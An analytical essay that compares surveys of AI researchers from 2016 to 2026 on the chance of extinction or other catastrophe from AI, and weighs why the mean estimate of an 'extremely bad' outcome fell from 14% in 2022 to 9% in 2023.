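By October 2023, researchers had been reading for months that their work might cause human extinction, and some were clearly annoyed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, and said that vague talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more urgent problems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, predicted a backlash against effective altruism, the movement behind some of AI Impacts' funders.

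These interviews show that the irritation existed, but not that it lowered the answers. Van Erven's regret came after he had answered, and Dietterich didn't answer. If many sceptics had done the same as Dietterich, the average answer would have been higher.

A backlash should have shown up most clearly in the question about misunderstanding, where researchers tired of hype could easily say so. But a slightly smaller share blamed misunderstanding largely or almost entirely. Support for safety research should also have dropped, and it didn't. The direct questions about extinction are the bluntest in the survey and should have provoked the strongest reaction, but the mean answers barely changed. A small group of researchers may have reacted this way, but there is little sign that it was common.

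### Researchers expected regulation to help

Some respondents may have thought AI was just as dangerous as before but that governments were more likely to deal with it. An advantage of this explanation is that their technical views need not have changed. Someone could still consider Russell's problem hard and important while expecting the law to prevent the worst. The explanation also predicts no change in the timelines, because they are about feasibility, not adoption.

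Trust in regulation explains the answers about bad outcomes less well. Expecting regulation to prevent extinction would also lower answers to the direct extinction questions. Such regulation would probably reduce ordinary harms too, such as discrimination or job losses, but the mean for "on balance bad" outcomes rose from 17% to 18%. There was also little regulation to rely on in October 2023. The EU was still negotiating its law, and the companies' commitments to the White House were voluntary.

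### Respondents avoided extreme answers

If respondents had become more moderate in general, as Mowshowitz suspects, that would explain why "extremely good" and "extremely bad" both lost probability on the long-run impact question. Six other questions offered five options from one extreme to the other in both years, so they provide a further test:

| Question | Middle option, 2022 | Middle option, 2023 | Two end options, 2022 | Two end options, 2023 |
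|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of Russell's problem | 24% | 32% | 25% | 18% |
| Value of working on it today | 33% | 39% | 18% | 17% |
| Difficulty of the problem | 29% | 30% | 31% | 24% |
| Concern comes from misunderstanding | 25% | 29% | 14% | 13% |
| Priority for AI safety research | 20% | 22% | 35% | 36% |
| Intelligence explosion argument is correct | 21% | 24% | 27% | 32% |

The 2023 figures are from Grace and colleagues and from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the results on the forum LessWrong. The share choosing the middle option rose on all six questions. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The real chance is higher, because the same people answered the three questions about Russell's problem. The share choosing the two end options fell on only four of the six questions,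 and the fall was large on two. On the intelligence explosion question it rose by five points.

The drift towards the middle is probably real, though uneven, and it fits more of the survey results than the other explanations do. It doesn't fit the direct extinction questions, where answers were as spread out in 2023 as in 2022, possibly because a blank box for a percentage has no visible middle option.

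This is also more a description than a cause. Mowshowitz suggests two causes, an influx of new people and a tendency to give "social cognition answers", by which he seems to mean answers that sound reasonable to their peers. If people were giving such answers, ChatGPT could have changed them without changing what anyone believed. A researcher in 2022 could write 30% for an extremely bad outcome as a private speculation. A year later that number was associated with one side of a public argument, and some people may have preferred not to take a side, even in an anonymous survey.

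### Different people answered

A change in the sample could produce almost any pattern of answers, so answers to the other questions can't rule it out as an explanation. But the added venues can't explain why the date for HLMI moved by thirteen years, because within the 2023 survey, researchers from the original and the added venues differed on that date by only about three months. The added venues may still have affected the answers about catastrophe.

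### Nobody asked respondents why

AI Impacts didn't ask respondents whether they had changed their minds since 2022, or why. Mowshowitz wanted the next survey to ask what had changed people's minds over the year. The answers would show whether respondents attributed the change to chatbots, regulation or hype, though people are sometimes wrong about why their opinions changed.

Respondents' written comments may help explain why the answers changed. In 2022, AI Impacts invited people to describe what shaped their answers about AI's long-run impact and what they saw as the most important misunderstandings about AI. If the 2023 comments often mention well-behaved chatbots or new laws and the 2022 comments don't, that would be better evidence for a cause than the averages are.

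### Reassurance or persistent concern

One could easily argue that the fall from 14% to 9% is good news, though nobody seems to have done so in print. Researchers had just watched AI improve faster than they expected and had brought their forecasts for HLMI forward by thirteen years. If powerful AI looked as dangerous to them now that it seemed closer, their estimates of catastrophe should have risen. Instead, one estimate fell, the others did not change, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

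Most writers who have published on the surveys emphasize that concern has persisted. Grace and colleagues conclude that worry about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community", because a majority of respondents in both years gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody working in AI worries about this. Mowshowitz calls existential risk "a highly mainstream concern within the field", though he adds that researchers don't see catastrophe as the default outcome. He also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who did a little unpaid consulting on the survey and considers both the concern and the shorter timelines significant.

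Journalists sometimes overstated the results. VentureBeat wrote that many opinions and projections had "dramatically changed", which is true of the timelines but not of the views on safety. In *Katja Grace*, TIME wrote that researchers all agreed on the need to prioritize AI safety research, but 22% of respondents wanted its priority to stay about the same and 8% wanted it lowered.

The argument that researchers became less worried relies on the long-run impact question and is hard to reconcile with the answers to the direct extinction questions, which didn't fall. The argument that researchers are still worried is better supported, but it doesn't show whether their worry decreased, because it relies mainly on the median, which can stay at 5% while the mean falls.

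## What earlier and later surveys of AI researchers show

The mean probability that researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. That looks more like a return to an earlier level than the start of a decline. It isn't clear whether the lower figure lasted. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results, and other surveys since then have asked different questions.

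### The 2016 survey

The first survey in the series, run in 2016, is the fairest comparison. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21%. All of those contacted had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used again in 2022. In both surveys, the question about long-run impact gave the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the same example of an extremely bad outcome. But AI Impacts added the direct extinction questions only in 2022, so nobody knows whether answers to those questions would also have been lower in 2016.

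| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "On balance bad", median | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| "On balance good", median | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| "Extremely good", median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 68% or 69% | 70% |

The rise from 2016 to 2022 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only two thirds of the 2016 respondents answered the question, and the answers in both years had a standard deviation of 22 points, like those to the general extinction question in 2022, a five-point difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 mean is therefore high compared with both the 2016 and 2023 means.

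The share of respondents who gave 10% or more in 2016 would be a useful second check, but the mean and median aren't enough to calculate it. A median of 5% implies only that at most about half of respondents gave 10% or more, so the share could have been close to the 48% of 2022 or the 38% of 2023.

The apparent change depends heavily on the starting year. The mean and median were the same in 2023 as in 2016, so someone comparing those two years might conclude that researchers were exactly as worried as before, despite seven years of progress that included ChatGPT.

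Researchers may have become more worried by mid-2022 and then less worried within about fifteen months. Or something about the 2022 survey may have raised its answers, such as less worried people quitting before they reached the question. The 2016 results don't show which happened, but they weaken the explanation that the 2022 mean was high because NeurIPS and ICML authors worry more than authors elsewhere. If that were the reason, the 2016 mean should have been high too.

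Although the 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on the same conferences, most of the 2022 authors can't have been on the 2016 list. The full 2022 list was about five times as long, and the 4,271 or so authors AI Impacts contacted were half of it.

AI Impacts uses the 2016 survey to argue that its reputation hasn't inflated the answers. Few researchers could have recognized the organisation in 2016, yet the median for "extremely bad" was the same as in 2023, when AI Impacts was much better known. The means also support this argument.

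The 2022 respondents also don't seem to have been unusually open to dramatic predictions. Grace and colleagues report that in all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. However, the median could have stayed the same even if the highest answers changed.

In other respects, opinion in 2023 had not returned to where it was in 2016. The median for "extremely good" halved between 2016 and 2022 and stayed at 10% in 2023, although some of that drop may reflect a preference for round numbers. Support for giving AI safety research more priority rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022 and also stayed at its new level. The researchers whose mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2023 were therefore less hopeful about the best outcome than those of 2016 and much more supportive of safety research,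 so that mean is a poor measure of how cautious researchers are in general.

### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, in which the median respondent gave only a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that they contacted 2,652 researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, of whom 20% responded. They also recontacted the 2016 respondents. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run impact.

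The five outcomes were almost the same as in AI Impacts' surveys, but most respondents were considering a different kind of machine. Zhang and colleagues defined "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". AI Impacts' definition of HLMI is much more demanding. A researcher might reasonably think that machines are less likely to end humanity if they outperform typical workers at most tasks than if they outperform everyone at every task.

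This could explain the lower median, but less capable machines should also be less likely to produce an extremely good outcome, and the median for that was 20%, the same as in 2016. The respondents in 2019 may have been more optimistic, or the new definition may have affected their fears more than their hopes.

Rounding can't explain the whole difference. At least half of the respondents answered 2% or less in 2019, but at most 42% did in 2023, because 58% answered 5% or more. The gap is at least eight points, and one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

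The median fell from 5% to 2% by 2019 and was back at 5% by 2022. The definition changed between the first two surveys, and AI Impacts returned to the old one for the third, so the wording alone could have produced this pattern. If the dip and recovery were real, they would suggest that worry was rising before ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues gave the recontacted researchers the 2016 definition. If those researchers answered the impact question much as the other respondents did, the definition probably mattered little. But only 84 recontacted researchers responded, and among the 49 whose answers Zhang and colleagues matched, even a shift in the forecast date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076 wasn't statistically significant.

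AI Impacts writes in its FAQ that the median probability of extinction or something similar "has always been at least 5%", a claim that people often repeat. This is true of the organisation's own published surveys, but a reader could take it to cover every survey of AI researchers, and the 2019 result is an exception.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that includes the experiment with rare events mainly reports on a forecasting tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, so it overlapped with AI Impacts' survey and ended before ChatGPT came out. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among the superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting events in other fields, the median was 0.38%.

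The experts' 3% is lower than the 5% from AI Impacts' general extinction question, but the tournament's question was much stricter. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a future in which billions survive under the permanent control of machines wouldn't count. The question also excluded disasters after 2100. AI Impacts' 100-year question is the closest equivalent, but it runs until 2123 and includes disempowerment.

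The same AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. Answers can therefore depend heavily on which disasters a question covers.

The respondents also differed. Those in the AI Impacts surveys spent about 15 minutes answering, whereas the tournament's AI experts were a small group who had agreed to spend months forecasting catastrophes and debating them with other participants. The extra time probably made their answers more considered, but few machine learning researchers would volunteer for such a long exercise. Karger and colleagues collected the forecasts in 2022, so the results can't show how opinion changed after ChatGPT.

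### The unpublished 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, and its FAQ describes the results as "coming soon". In July 2025, AlexChalk asked forum users for newer evidence on the 5% figure (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied on 30 July that the 2024 results should be out soon. The journal article she and her colleagues published that October covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 2024 results still didn't appear to be public in early December 2026.

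The delayed 2024 answers would be the best available evidence on whether the fall was real. A mean of about 9% for "extremely bad" would suggest that 2022 was the unusual year, while a mean of about 14% would suggest that 2023 was a temporary dip or that something about the 2023 survey lowered the answers.

A comparison between 2023 and 2024 could also avoid some of the problems with the earlier one. If AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues and again nearly everyone finished the questionnaire, neither the venues nor the dropouts would distort the change. If about 1,300 people answered the general extinction question each time, the margin of error on the change in the mean would be about 1.8 points, compared with 3.8 points for 2022 to 2023.

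Grace wrote the FAQ after running the 2024 survey, so her statement there that the median "has always been at least 5%" might include that year's result. The statement doesn't cover the mean or the 10% share, which are the figures that fell.

### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from the same year, asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, fewer than were about malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). Because the question asked for only one worry, the 3.4% leaves out researchers who worry about extinction but worry more about something else.

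The team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between 2020 and early 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the final dataset contains 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which is about the share of those invited who started the survey. AI Impacts gives 4% in its FAQ, which is about the share who are in the final dataset. The 7.6% figure is probably the better one to compare with the 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which includes everyone who answered at least one question.

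The 3.4% and the 38% to 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome in 2023 come from questions that measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that concern collapsed within a year. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of an epidemic of fake news could name fake news as the top worry, especially since it is already happening. Another who thinks the chance of extinction is only 2% could still name extinction, because it would be so much worse than anything else.

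The 3.4% in the paper's abstract also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, though both are close to what AI Impacts asks about in its direct extinction questions. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of the answers, and perhaps less, because one answer could belong to up to three categories. That maximum is still a small minority, but it is more than twice the 3.4%.

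O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The first point is reasonable, and AI Impacts itself warns against relying on the forecasts. The second is less convincing, because answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ranged from zero to well over 50%, which clearly shows their disagreement. A fairer complaint is that AI Impacts chose the subject. Someone who never thinks about extinction will still give a number if a survey asks for one, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues' open question shows what comes to mind first.

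They asked the question only once, so their paper can't show whether answers changed after ChatGPT. It does suggest that most researchers remained positive about AI in 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal and 9% said the risks are greater. Researchers who see more benefits than risks may still have a substantial fear of catastrophe, as AI Impacts found among the optimists in 2023.

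O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues with similar results. Of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 21% were simply positive. The response rate was 8%. Bao and colleagues sorted people by their perceptions of risks and benefits, so these shares can't be converted into probabilities of extinction either.

### Agreement with statements about catastrophe

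*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on a subject closer to AI Impacts'. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

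A researcher can easily hold both views, for example by thinking that a 5% chance of disaster deserves attention and that people who talk about 50% are exaggerating. This makes it impossible to convert the 77% into a probability and compare it with the answers from 2022 or 2023.

Even if the questions had matched, the sample would make comparison difficult. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and researchers from an AI safety fellowship. Safety researchers were about 9% of the respondents, and they disagreed much more strongly than academics or people in industry with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. With 111 respondents, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about nine points, so the survey could barely have detected a change as large as the ten-point fall between 2022 and 2023.

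*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports longer interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and major AI companies, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

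Interviews like these are good for finding out how people reason, but 25 prominent researchers aren't a random sample of the field, and calling a risk severe doesn't put a number on it. The split between academics and company researchers still matters for AI Impacts' surveys, because a change in the mix of respondents' employers could change the average answer.

### Whether researchers want AI to slow down

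The most recent evidence is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Sandle's summary doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, response rate or question wording, all of which affect how to interpret the result. Almost everyone in that majority could want only a modest slowdown, and if worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate support for both slowing and stopping.

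Even a perfect survey on whether to slow AI development couldn't be compared directly with the extinction answers from 2022 and 2023, because researchers can support a slowdown without having raised their estimate of extinction risk. One might worry about unemployment or the power of a few companies. Another might have put the risk of extinction at 5% all along, but see more reason to slow down as the most dangerous systems come closer.

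Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed, according to Tech Brew. This doesn't show that four in ten wanted a slowdown, because some of them may have been happy with the current speed.

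Together with Sandle's report, these results might suggest that researchers have become more cautious since 2023, which would be a shift in the opposite direction from the fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023. But the three surveys asked different groups of people different questions, and those differences could easily explain the apparent shift.
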